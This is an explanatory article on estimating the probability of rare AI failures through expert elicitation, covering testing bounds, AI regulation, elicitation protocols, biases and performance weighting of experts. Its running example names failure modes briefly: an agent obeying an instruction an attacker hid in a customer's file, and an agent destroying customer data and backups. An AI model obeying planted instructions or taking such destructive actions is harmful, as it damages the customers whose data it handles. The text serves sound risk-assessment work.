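# Expert Elicitation of the Probability of Rare AI Failures

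## What it means to estimate the probability of a failure nobody has seen

Expert elicitation is a documented procedure for obtaining probabilities from specialists about quantities that nobody can measure before a decision is due. An analyst defines the quantity, questions a panel about it, and combines their answers into a single probability or range. Analysts have used the procedure for earthquake hazard, nuclear waste storage and climate change. More recently, researchers have used it for AI failures, including failures with no recorded case.

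Suppose a hosting company uses an AI agent (a program that uses a language model to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) to maintain its customers' databases. The agent went live last week and will handle about a million tasks a year. In 10,000 test tasks, it never deleted both a customer's data and the backups, though it has the permissions to do so. The company's insurer wants a numerical estimate of the probability that such a deletion will happen in the next twelve months.

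A failure mode is a distinct way a system can go wrong, and one bad outcome can have several. The agent might misread a request to clear out old copies, obey an instruction that an attacker has hidden in a customer's file, or mistake the live database for a test database whose name differs by one letter. The insurer cares only about the loss, but the experts have to reason about each failure mode, so their total estimate depends on how many modes someone has thought to list.

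A probability can be either a frequency or a degree of belief. A frequency is the share of cases in a long series in which the event happens, such as the number of deletions per million tasks. A degree of belief is how strongly a person expects the event, given what that person knows. One way to measure it is with a bet. Someone whose probability is 2% would pay up to two cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the deletion happens. The insurer is asking for a degree of belief, because the agent's next twelve months will occur only once. But the experts will mostly base their answers on a frequency that they do not know exactly.

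They can express that uncertainty in quantiles. A quantile is the value below which an expert places a stated share of the probability. Suppose an expert gives 0.00125, 0.05 and 2 deletions a year as her 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. The chance of at least one deletion in the year would be about 5% if the true rate were her middle value, and 86% if it were her 95% quantile. The insurer needs the chance averaged over her whole range, which is about 17%, more than three times the figure from the middle value alone. This average assumes that her uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale through the three values.

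An expert is well calibrated if the events she gives a probability of x happen about x of the time. For example, about one in ten of the events she puts at 10% will happen, and true values will fall below her 5% quantile about one time in twenty. Calibration is a property of a series of judgments, not of a single forecast, and for very small probabilities the series needed to check it is impractically long. An expert would have to make hundreds of thousands of one-in-a-million forecasts before anyone could tell whether the events were really ten times as likely.

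### Three grades of "unseen"

An unseen failure mode is one with no recorded case in the system under study. That covers three rather different states of knowledge.

Some failure modes have already occurred in other systems. If another vendor's agent has wiped a customer's backups, the experts have a case to study and perhaps a rough rate to start from. They then have to judge how far this evidence applies to the agent they are assessing, by considering whether it has the same permissions, kind of underlying model and sort of customers.

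Other failure modes have only been described. Someone has worked out how a hidden instruction could reach the agent and what would have to go wrong afterward, but nobody has observed the whole sequence. The experts therefore have no observed rate to transfer, but they can still judge how likely each step is, and some of the steps may have happened separately.

An analyst cannot ask a panel about a failure mode that nobody has imagined, because there is nothing to describe. The panel can at most set aside some probability for "anything else", and the experts' knowledge of databases or language models gives only weak guidance on how much.

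The grade depends on who is asking as well as on the failure, because one company may have recorded a failure that another has never imagined. A wider search can therefore sometimes turn an unimagined failure mode into one with a known case.

### Why testing does not settle it

The natural reply to the insurer is to run more tests. Let $p$ be the chance that the agent destroys a customer's data on any one task, and assume that $p$ is the same for every task and that the tasks are independent. The chance of $n$ clean tasks in a row is then $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%; with any larger $p$, a run this clean would turn up less than one time in twenty. Solving $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ gives

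$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Ten thousand tests without a failure therefore put the upper bound at 3 in 10,000 per task. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure. If one test fails, the bound rises to about $4.7/n$, and the same claim takes about 4.7 million tests.

The bound is an upper limit rather than a best guess, so the true rate may be far below it. But if the true rate were at the bound, 3 in 10,000, an agent that handles a million tasks a year would destroy some customer's data about 300 times a year. The company's tests are therefore compatible with any annual probability of a deletion from nearly zero to nearly one. To show that the annual probability is below 1%, the company would have to show that $p$ is below about one in a hundred million, which takes about 300 million clean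 trials, or 300 years of the agent's work. In general, showing that the annual probability is at most some small $q$ takes about $3/q$ years' worth of clean use.

All this assumes that the trials are like real use, and usually they are not. A thousand runs of one scripted task are not a thousand independent trials. Testers seldom reproduce the odd combinations that real customers create, and an attacker will look for the inputs that the testers missed. The checks also have to catch the failures. If they catch only half, the bound doubles to $6/n$. When the company updates the model, the old trials count only to the extent that the new version behaves like the old one.

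Bayesian statistics, which assigns degrees of belief to the possible values of $p$, has the same problem. An analyst who starts out treating every value of $p$ as equally plausible, and then sees $n$ trials without a failure, gets almost the same 95% bound of $3/n$. An analyst who was already fairly sure that $p$ was tiny gets a much lower bound. With so few trials relative to how small $p$ is claimed to be, the result depends mostly on the starting belief, so it matters a great deal whose belief it is and what it is based on.

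Experts could help here because they know things about the agent that the count of clean trials leaves out. Suppose three safeguards stand between a mistaken command and the loss of the backups, and each lets through one bad command in a hundred. A few hundred or a few thousand trials of each safeguard are enough to give a rough estimate of its failure rate. If the safeguards fail independently, all three will fail together on about one bad command in a million. But a stolen administrator password might defeat all three at once. Someone has to judge whether the failures are independent, and that judgment can change the answer by a factor of thousands.

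### Who asks for such estimates

An international guide for safety standards defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) uses the same definition. Lawmakers have begun to require developers of the most powerful AI models to assess risks, but the main texts differ in how much they require about probability.

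The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI goes furthest. It is voluntary, but the European Commission accepts adherence to it as a way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act (*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the code; xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires signatories to "estimate the probability and severity of harm" for each systemic risk, meaning a large-scale risk specific to the most advanced models. They must use methods that are "at least state-of-the-art" and report the estimates to the EU's AI Office.

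Signatories may express the estimate as a probability distribution or a percentage range, but they may also write "moderate", or place the risk in a table at "unlikely" and "high" impact. People attach very different probabilities to a word like "unlikely", and nobody can check such a word for calibration. The chapter also allows better methods, since it lists expert panels as a possible source of information and lets developers use aggregate forecasts to estimate how soon their models will reach a higher risk tier. Signatories must also add a safety margin when they judge whether a risk is acceptable, and in setting it they must consider the uncertainties of their assessments. One example given is the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", which a signatory could take into account only by recording estimates and comparing them with outcomes.

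The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires less. It covers developers that train models with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, and puts the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above 500 million dollars. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their risk assessments and the results. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of the models, by default every three months. The duties, as codified in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, do not require developers to give a probability. The thresholds they must define concern what a model can do, which they can describe without estimating how often harm will follow.

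The bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes likelihood but gives no figure. It covers a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than a billion dollars in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or a model's escape from its developer's control. "Material" presumably excludes very remote possibilities, but the bill does not specify how remote. It is also hard to call a failure mode foreseeable if nobody has imagined it.

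New York's RAISE Act uses almost the same definition. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, requires large developers to describe "in detail" how they handle catastrophic risk and to publish the same kind of summaries as in California. As in California, the transparency requirements do not include a probability. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. From 2028, a state office will publish aggregated information on those incidents every year, which may eventually give experts some of the rates they now lack.

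All three texts are aimed at the developers of the most powerful models, so the hosting company would owe its estimate to its insurer and not to a regulator. The texts also don't settle how to make such an estimate. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, points out that the EU's code requires state-of-the-art methods without defining them, and that the field has not agreed on what they are. A developer could satisfy the wording by convening a panel, whether or not the panel's estimate was credible.

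### Five premises

An estimate is credible here if someone who had no part in making it has good reason to act on it. An elicited probability of an unseen AI failure must meet five conditions to be credible. If it fails any of them, it may still be a useful record of what some experts thought, but the insurer should not use it to set a premium.

1. The event has a definition sharp enough for people to count it. Two auditors with the complete logs should agree, a year later, on how many deletions took place. Does it count if the customer had kept a private copy? If the experts have answered that differently in their heads, they have estimated different things. The billion-dollar line in the California and New York laws passes this test better than the words "materially contribute".

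2. Someone can check the experts' skill, and the skill carries over to the target question, the one whose answer is wanted and not known. Analysts can score experts on seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will learn and the experts do not know. A good score on last year's database outages shows something about an expert. It may not show much about her judgment of a failure that has never happened.

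3. The pooling rule, the formula that turns several experts' probabilities into one, does not decide the answer. Suppose three experts put the deletion at one in 10, one in 1,000 and one in 100,000. Their ordinary average is about one in 30. Their geometric mean (the cube root of the product) is one in 1,000. The insurer would charge very different premiums on those two figures, and the experts have said nothing to choose between them.

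4. The list of failure modes is nearly complete. When analysts add up the probabilities of the failure modes on a list, any mode missing from it contributes zero, so omissions push the total in one direction only, down. Jackson and colleagues see this as a central difficulty in carrying over probabilistic risk assessment, the method that estimates the chance of an accident from the chains of events leading to it. The method assumes that engineers can broadly identify the failure modes in advance. That works well for systems with well-understood components, and much less well for a general-purpose model in an open-ended setting.

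5. The system and its use stay as they were when the experts judged them. The hosting company may install a new model in March, give the agent access to billing in June, and by autumn have customers who use it in ways that nobody on the panel considered. The estimate would then describe an agent that no longer exists.

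## How a panel of experts is chosen and questioned

The insurer has no good way to choose a single database engineer to ask for an estimate. *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts* (Hanea, Hemming and Nane, 2021) reviews research in which people with better credentials or recommendations from peers did not make better judgments about uncertain facts. The average estimate of a varied group tends to be more accurate than that of one well-credentialed person. Analysts therefore question a panel, using a protocol, which is a fixed series of steps for collecting the answers.

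Four protocols for questioning experts are relevant here. In Delphi, experts answer anonymously in two or more rounds and see a summary of everyone's answers between rounds. In SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, a facilitator leads a meeting in which the group agrees on one probability distribution. In IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), experts estimate privately, discuss, and then revise privately. The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee designed the SSHAC procedure in the 1990s for earthquake studies at American nuclear sites. In this procedure, a team of experts hears the advocates of rival models and builds a single hazard model, while a second panel reviews the work as it goes along.

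### One elicitation from start to finish

In *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, O'Hagan (2019) describes a SHELF workshop he ran in July 2014 for a UK Department of Health project. He changed some details of the account for clarity. The project required an estimate of how many long-term conditions, such as diabetes and heart disease, people aged 85 and over would have in 2035.

O'Hagan recommends a panel of four to eight experts. He would not invite anyone who naturally defers to another member, and he would ask a very senior expert with fixed opinions to send them in writing. One panel had five members: a statistician, a director of public health, a health service officer, a policy analyst and an epidemiologist. Before a SHELF workshop, the client drafts a file of the relevant evidence, and the experts add any other evidence they know of.

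O'Hagan asked the panel to estimate the percentage change in the rate of conditions per thousand people, rather than the number of conditions, because good data already existed on the current rate and the future population. All five experts had to agree on the exact definition of this quantity before anyone estimated it. At this stage, a panel on the database agent would agree on what counts as a deletion.

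The experts spent the morning on training, a practice question and a review of the evidence, and began work on the real question at 14:15. Each expert privately wrote down a lowest and a highest plausible value. In SHELF, the facilitator tests this range by asking the expert to imagine a report that the true value lies just outside it. An expert who would believe the report should widen the range. Each expert then gave a median (the 50% quantile) and two quartiles (the 25% and 75% quantiles).

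The experts saw one another's answers only at this point. The answers differed widely, and the experts explained their reasons. O'Hagan then asked what a rational, impartial observer would believe after seeing all the estimates and hearing the discussion, so the experts did not have to reach the same opinion themselves. He named three values, and the group agreed on the probability that such an observer would give each one. In his experience, groups have always been able to agree on this. He then fitted a curve to the three probabilities, and the experts approved it.

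The written record of a SHELF workshop reports what people said without naming them. In this workshop, the group gave a 20% chance to a rise of more than 4%, although four of the five experts had privately put it at 25% or more. O'Hagan questioned the figure and the experts had reasons for it, but nobody wrote them down. A reader therefore cannot tell whether the experts learned something from the discussion or only became more confident.

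### Where the other protocols differ

| | Delphi | SHELF | IDEA | SSHAC (Level 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Varies, usually no formal file | Shared file before the first estimate | Mostly after the first estimate | Team gathers all relevant data and models |
| First answer | Private | Private | Private | Team's preliminary model |
| Contact between experts | Anonymous summaries | Open discussion with a facilitator | Discussion with a facilitator | Workshops where advocates defend their models |
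| Final answer | Analyst pools the last round | Group agrees on one distribution | Analyst pools private revisions | Team's final model, after peer review |

Delphi is cheap because nobody has to travel, but experts who never meet can misunderstand the task without anyone noticing. In the first of its Delphi exercises to ask for full probability distributions, the European Food Safety Authority emailed the experts detailed instructions. O'Hagan recounts that their answers showed they had either not read or not understood them.

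Facilitators can also run IDEA by email, usually over two to six weeks. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* (Hemming, Burgman and colleagues) recommends 10 to 20 participants and an opening meeting to explain the task. Experts receive most background data only after their first estimates, so that they start from their own reasoning and sources. SHELF facilitators circulate the evidence first, so that nobody forgets part of it. For the database agent, facilitators would have to choose whether to tell the panel about the 10,000 clean tests before or after its first estimates. Neither guide cites a direct comparison of the two orders.

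SSHAC studies have four levels of effort, and the cost rises sharply between Level 2 and Level 3. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes three workshops for a Level 3 study. Participants identify the data at the first, advocates of rival models debate those models at the second, and the team defends its preliminary model at the third. The review panel follows the whole project and must sign a closing letter. NRC acknowledges that no quantitative test can show whether the result covers the full range of defensible views, so confidence in it rests on the procedure and the reviewers' endorsement. These are good evidence that the team was diligent but much weaker evidence that the probabilities are right.

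The NRC also has a method for deciding whether an old study is still valid. Analysts carry out a small Level 1 study with the new information and compare it with the original. The hosting company could do the same when it installs a new model in March.

### The four-step question

An IDEA panel that estimates a quantity, such as the number of deletions per million tasks, answers four questions about it. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy*, used this wording, given here in IDEA's order:

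1. "Realistically, what do you think the LOWEST plausible value could be?"
2. "Realistically, what do you think the HIGHEST plausible value could be?"
3. "Realistically, what is your BEST response?"
4. "How confident are you that the interval you created [...] could capture the true value?" (from 50% to 100%)

The questions are designed to reduce overconfidence, the habit of giving ranges that are too narrow. *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues, 2010) found that experts were less overconfident when they chose their own confidence level than when the analyst set one, such as 80%. The order of the questions is meant to make experts consider extremes before they settle on a best guess, but there is less evidence that this helps. In three experiments with 550 people, Mandel and colleagues found that asking for the range first made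 no significant difference to the accuracy of best guesses in eight of nine tests. Their participants were members of the public answering general questions, so experts might still benefit.

Analysts convert the ranges to a common confidence level before showing them to the group. Suppose an expert's best guess is 1 deletion per million tasks, and she is 60% confident that the rate lies between 0.2 and 4. To get an 80% range, the analyst multiplies each distance from the best guess by 80/60. The top rises to 5, but the bottom falls below zero, so the analyst sets it to zero, a rate the expert never called plausible. She can correct the range in the second round, but widening it on a logarithmic scale would suit rare failures better.

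If the question is instead whether at least one deletion will happen this year, IDEA omits the fourth step because people struggle to say how confident they are in a probability.

### Four biases

People who see a number before they answer tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. O'Hagan asked about 180 people on his courses how likely it was that the 2011 census had counted more than 8 million Muslims in England and Wales, and how likely that it had counted more than 2 million. Those who got the 8 million question first gave higher probabilities, on average, to both. SHELF facilitators therefore let the experts give the first numbers, and the food safety authority's version of Delphi does the same. SSHAC analysts show early results only relative to a base case, so that the team cannot anchor on a particular level of shaking.

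Availability is the tendency to judge things as common when examples come easily to mind. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people heard lists of men's and women's names, and most wrongly judged that the sex with the more famous names had more names on the list. One notorious case of an agent wiping a company's data could similarly lead a panel to overestimate how often such failures happen. SHELF's evidence file and SSHAC's search for all relevant models address this bias most directly. IDEA and Delphi rely more on the experts reminding one another of what they have missed.

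Overconfidence is the bias that matters most for rare failures. Haran's dissertation on overconfidence cites research in which people's 90% ranges typically contained the right answer about half the time. One reason may be that people do not distinguish between high levels of confidence. O'Hagan asked course participants for an upper limit on the length of a taxi journey to Heathrow. The average was about 90 minutes, whether he first asked for a limit they were 95% sure of or one they were "almost sure" of. This was a single small sample. The insurer's figure, however, depends heavily on the top of the expert's range, where she is least reliable. SHELF facilitators avoid the problem by relying on quartiles, but the curve the analyst fits then determines the extremes. In SSHAC studies, the team leader presses experts on the limits of their ranges.

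Junior panel members may also defer to senior ones and withhold what they know. Delphi prevents this through anonymity and IDEA through private final answers, while SHELF depends on who is invited and on an alert facilitator. SSHAC relies on defined roles and open challenge. A field test of IDEA suggests that such deference would do little to improve a panel's estimates. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, asked 76 people to estimate 14 quantities on the Great Barrier Reef, such as water temperature and starfish density, before the measurements came in. The 13 participants whom peers had named as experts were not detectably more accurate than the six named as novices, though six is a small sample. No peer had recommended the most accurate participants.

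NRC says the most effective way to counter such biases is to make experts aware of them. Hanea and colleagues are more doubtful because they found no rigorous measurement of how much training improves the judgments of panels like these.

### Whether discussion improves the answers

In the reef study, Hemming and colleagues randomly divided the participants into eight groups, and 58 people stayed for the second round. Of the 44 who changed at least one best guess after the discussion, 36 became more accurate overall. The group averages improved less. When they changed, they moved toward the truth only about 52% of the time. Six of the eight groups still improved overall, so the helpful changes must have been larger than the harmful ones.

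Some of the largest corrections fixed misreadings. One participant changed an estimate of starfish density from 60 per survey tow to 0.6 during the discussion. In an example from the IDEA guide by Hemming and colleagues, a group's average for the same reef fell from 10.16 to 0.32 after only three members revised their answers. The true value was 0.14.

Averaging individuals' estimates reduced error more than discussion did. The median error score was 0.042 for individuals in the first round, 0.032 for the groups' averages before any discussion, and 0.027 for the groups after discussion. The study had no control group, so some of the improvement after discussion might have come from considering the questions a second time.

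Hanea and colleagues know of no well-powered experiment that compares whole protocols. In one small test with three experts, the answer the group reached through SHELF was better than any of their initial estimates. Discussion therefore seems to help on balance, mainly by clearing up misunderstandings, but the evidence comes from ordinary quantities. If the question is about starfish, an answer a hundred times higher than the rest is probably a mistake, but two experts could disagree that much about the database agent even if both understood the question.

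### Who counts as an expert on AI failures

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), which uses IDEA to estimate AI risks, points to a lack of experts who know both AI and the field where the harm would occur. For example, an engineer who understands why a language model confuses two databases may never have restored a backup, and an administrator who has restored hundreds may know nothing about hidden instructions.

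The IDEA guide counts anyone who can understand the question as an expert. The insurer could therefore recruit model engineers, database administrators, security testers and people who handle claims for lost data. The analyst can divide the question so that each expert judges the part they know, and the experts can teach one another the rest during the discussion. Averaging everyone's answers to every part would mix knowledge with guesswork. If the insurer instead recruits fewer than five people, all of whom know both fields, a single extreme answer can move the average a long way.

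It is harder to decide what role the developer's staff should have, because they hold the logs, test results and records of near misses, but their employer benefits from a low estimate. (The insurer may prefer a high one.) Under NRC's guidelines, a conflict of interest does not automatically disqualify anyone, but it is good practice to record it. SSHAC's separation of roles offers more protection. The developer's staff could present their evidence and defend their view of the risk, as the advocates of a seismic model do, and leave the estimate to people without a stake in it.

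NRC also warns that when a sponsor has already chosen a reactor design approved for a certain level of shaking, the analysis may be biased toward a result below that level. It advises keeping the numerical results from the evaluators until late in the project. An AI panel likewise should not know the probability at which the insurer would refuse cover or the developer would have to delay a release. These precautions don't help if the developer withholds an embarrassing log, though the record can list what the panel requested and did not receive.

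People who worry about AI may also be more likely to accept an invitation. Even the reef study, on a much less contentious subject, got first-round answers from only 76 of the 305 people who received an email. Suppose an analyst invites 40 people to assess the database agent, and half of them would put the annual chance of a deletion at 10% and half at 1%. If half of the first group accepts but only a quarter of the second, the panel has ten people who say 10% and five who say 1%. Their average estimate is 7%, while the average for all 40 would have been 5.5%.

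The analyst can reduce the problem by inviting people from a defined list, such as everyone who maintains a certain kind of database software, and paying them for their time. A one-question poll of all the invitees, including those who decline, would show how far the panel differs from the list. If enough invitees answer and they split evenly, the analyst can bring the average back to 5.5% by giving each camp half the weight.

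## Seed questions and the scoring of experts

Giving each camp half the weight corrects for who accepted the invitation, but a poor judge in either camp still counts as much as a good one. In the reef study, peer recommendations did not identify the good judges. An analyst can learn more by scoring the panel on seed questions from the experts' own field. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives an example from a study of foodborne illness at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Analysts asked 48 experts how many of 11,277 raw ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The answer was 200, and the experts' middle estimates averaged 533.

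The best-known method for turning such answers into weights is the Classical Model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed in the late 1980s and named after classical hypothesis testing. The analyst treats each expert's quantiles as a hypothesis and measures how well the true answers fit it. Experts whose quantiles fit well get more weight on the target questions, a practice known as performance weighting. The alternative is equal weighting, which needs no seed questions.

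### How the scores work

Each expert gives 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for about ten seeds and for every target question. The three quantiles divide the possible values into four bins. If an expert's quantiles are right, the true values should fall into the bins 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Call these expected shares $p$, and call the shares that the analyst actually finds over $N$ seeds $s$. The relative information measures the gap between the two:

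$$I(s,p)=\sum_{i=1}^{4}s_i\ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}$$

It is zero when the shares match exactly, and it grows as they move apart. An empty bin adds nothing to the sum. If the expert's quantiles are right and the seeds are independent, $2N\,I(s,p)$ roughly follows a chi-square distribution with 3 degrees of freedom (there are four bins, but the last share follows from the other three). The expert's statistical accuracy is the tail probability of that distribution:

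$$\text{statistical accuracy}=P\left(\chi^2_3\ge 2N\,I(s,p)\right)$$

The score is a p-value, the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck. A score near 1 means a good fit, and a score near 0 means that bad luck alone would rarely produce so poor a fit.

Statistical accuracy does little to discourage very wide ranges. An expert whose ranges are so wide that they always contain the truth, with five true values on each side of her medians, still scores 0.55 on ten seeds. The model therefore has a second score, informativeness, which compares the expert's distribution with a flat one. For each question, the analyst takes the span from the lowest to the highest value that anyone on the panel gave, including the true value if it is known, and usually adds 10% at each end. If $r_i$ is the share of that span taken up by the expert's bin $i$, then

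$$\text{informativeness}=\sum_{i=1}^{4}p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{r_i}$$

and the analyst averages this over the questions. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, work through some cases on a scale from 0 to 100. Quantiles of 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55, and quantiles of 5, 15 and 25 score about 1.2. Informativeness isn't quite the same as narrowness, though. Quantiles of 15, 17 and 75 score as high as 40, 50 and 60, because they pack 45% of the probability between 15 and 17. When the panel's answers span more than about four powers of ten, as they easily could for a rare failure, analysts do the calculation on a logarithmic scale.

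An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, as long as her statistical accuracy reaches a cut-off $\alpha$. Below the cut-off, her weight is zero:

$$w\propto\begin{cases}\text{statistical accuracy}\times\text{informativeness} & \text{if statistical accuracy}\ge\alpha\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, explains that the cut-off is there so that an expert gets the highest long-run score only by stating quantiles she believes. The theory requires a cut-off but doesn't determine its value. The software therefore tries each expert's score as the cut-off, computes the weighted average of the remaining experts' assessments, and scores that average on the seed questions as if it were another expert. It keeps the cut-off whose average scores best.

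Analysts can also recompute the weights for each question, using the informativeness of each expert's answer to that one question. An expert who gives a wide range on a subject she knows little about then counts for less on that question.

### Two experts and ten seeds

Suppose the insurer's panel contains a database administrator and a model engineer, and both answer ten seed questions about the hosting company's records. For one seed, they estimate the percentage of test tasks in which the agent requested confirmation before deleting a file. The administrator gives wide ranges. The engineer gives much narrower ones, and six of the ten true values fall outside the engineer's ranges.

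| | Administrator | Engineer |
|---|---|---|
| True values in the four bins | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| $I(s,p)$ | 0.044 | 0.751 |
| $2N\,I(s,p)$ | 0.89 | 15.0 |
| Statistical accuracy | 0.83 | 0.0018 |
| Informativeness (assumed) | 0.55 | 1.2 |
| Product | 0.46 | 0.0022 |
| Weight with no cut-off | 99.5% | 0.5% |

The administrator has the highest score for statistical accuracy possible with ten seeds, since a perfect score would require half a true value to fall into a bin. The engineer is more than twice as informative, but this has little effect on the weights because statistical accuracy varies by factors of hundreds or thousands between experts, while informativeness varies by a factor of a few. If the cut-off were 0.05, the usual threshold for a p-value, the engineer would get no weight.

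If the administrator puts the chance of a deletion this year at 10% and the engineer puts it at 0.1%, equal weighting gives about 5%, while performance weighting gives almost exactly the administrator's 10%.

The result depends on very few answers. If one of the engineer's misses on each side moved into the neighbouring bin, making the counts 2, 3, 3 and 2, the engineer's statistical accuracy would rise to 0.10 and their weight to 21%. A slightly different choice of seeds could have the same effect.

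Ten seed questions reveal gross overconfidence only some of the time. Cooke (2013), in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, simulated an expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 60% of the time. On ten seeds, this expert scores below 0.05 in 54% of cases and has a 14% chance of outscoring a perfectly calibrated expert. On five seeds, that chance is 24%. Hanea and Nane warn against reading much into differences between good scores. In one of their examples, two experts give identical ranges, but one gets four medians exactly right. The Classical Model counts a true value that equals the median as lying below it, so the expert with the exact medians scores 0.39 and the other scores 0.83.

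An expert with a weight of zero can still contribute, because every expert's answers help set the range of possible values. In a study of melting ice sheets that Hanea and Nane describe, two experts received all the weight, but removing a third expert, whose weight was zero, cut the combination's statistical accuracy from 0.7 to 0.3. This supports using a full panel, but it also raises doubts about the method's stability.

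### Performance weighting against equal weighting

Most experts do badly on these tests. Cooke and colleagues collected 49 studies done since 2006, with 530 experts and 580 seeds, and about three-quarters of the experts scored below 0.05. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, report that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 of those studies were statistically accurate. Combining experts' judgments helps a great deal, whichever method the analyst uses. Hanea and Nane scored 222 combinations from 74 studies. A third of the combinations used equal weights, and fewer than 7% of the 222 scored below 0.05. Weights based on seed questions therefore have to improve on an equal-weight average that is already fairly good.

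Performance weighting, as expected, nearly always scores better on the seeds used to set the weights. The harder test is to score it on other seeds. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, ran this test on 33 studies of subjects as varied as volcanoes, invasive carp and childhood obesity. They computed the weights from 80% of the seeds in each study, scored both kinds of average on the other 20%, and repeated this for every such split. Performance weighting had the higher product of statistical accuracy and informativeness in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this lopsided would have a probability of 0.001.

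Performance weighting had a much smaller advantage on held-out seeds than on the original seeds. The product of statistical accuracy and informativeness was typically 3.4 times as high with performance weights as with equal weights on the original seeds, but 1.4 times as high on held-out seeds. On the held-out seeds, performance weighting had about three-quarters of the statistical accuracy of equal weighting, but it scored higher overall because its distributions were about twice as informative.

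Cooke and colleagues extended the test to all 49 studies and found the same pattern. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 42, although its average statistical accuracy was lower, at 0.43 against 0.54. A perfectly calibrated expert would average about 0.5, so they regard the loss of accuracy as modest and well worth the gain in informativeness. They note that doubling informativeness corresponds roughly to halving the width of a 90% range.

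That is a good trade for someone who wants to know how much nitrogen a wetland removes, but a more doubtful one for the insurer. The earlier expert's estimates of 0.00125, 0.05 and 2 deletions a year implied a chance of about 17% that a deletion would happen. If her range were half as wide on a logarithmic scale, with the same middle value, its top would fall from 2 to about 0.3 and the implied chance to about 8%. The narrower range might be right. But if it only reflects overconfidence, the premium is less than half of what it should be, and the product of the two scores can still go up.

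Cooke and colleagues also tested whether the differences between experts are real or due to chance. For each seed question, they randomly reassigned the panel's answers among the experts, so that a "scrambled" expert might have one person's answer to the first seed and someone else's to the next. They did this 1,000 times for each study. If the experts differed only by chance, the real panel's average statistical accuracy should fall in the top 5% of the scrambled results in two or three of the 49 studies. It did so in 20, and the probability of that happening by chance is less than one in a trillion.

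The scrambling tests are the best evidence that some experts are better than others at stating their uncertainty, at least on the day they were tested. An expert who was tired or had misunderstood the instructions would do badly on every seed, and that would also show up as a real difference. The tests also don't show that an analyst can identify the better experts from a handful of seeds. Cooke and colleagues describe a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seeds, in which eight experts received weight for at least one choice of 13 of the seeds. For seven of those eight, the weight ranged from 0 to 1 depending on which 13 were chosen. They say the tests support the method, not any specific set of weights.

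Cooke is an author of most of this work, but Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020) tested the Classical Model without him in *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments*, using 58 participants and 13 questions from the reef study. They converted the four-step answers to quantiles and computed weights within each of the eight groups. The best versions of performance weighting raised the median product of the scores from 0.41 to between 0.50 and 0.60. The median statistical accuracy didn't change, so the gain was again in informativeness. The improvement was modest even though they scored the averages on the same questions that had set the weights, which favours performance weighting. They conclude that performance weighting can help but isn't guaranteed to in any particular case.

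### The objections of Clemen and of Lin and Cheng

Robert Clemen was the first to ask, in 2008, whether the advantage of performance weighting would hold on new questions. As Colson and Cooke recount, he removed one seed at a time, recomputed the weights from the rest, and used them to predict the missing seed. Performance weighting did better in 9 of the 14 studies he examined, which could easily be chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng applied the same procedure to more studies. In 2008 they found a significant advantage for performance weighting in 28 studies, but a year later they found no significant difference in 40 studies.

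Cooke's main reply is that removing one seed at a time is biased against performance weighting, and he has a neat example. Two experts predict a series of coin tosses. One gives heads a probability of 0.8 and the other gives it 0.2. After equal numbers of heads and tails, both fit the data equally well, and each gets half the weight. Now remove one tail. The expert who favours heads suddenly fits four times as well and gets four-fifths of the weight, so the combined probability of heads becomes

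$$\tfrac{4}{5}\times 0.8+\tfrac{1}{5}\times 0.2=0.68$$

The analyst then uses this combination to predict the missing tail and gives it a probability of only 0.32 instead of 0.5. A missing head likewise gets 0.32. Over ten tosses, the likelihood of the data falls by a factor of about 100, although nothing is wrong with the original weights. In general, removing a seed question raises the weight of whoever got it wrong.

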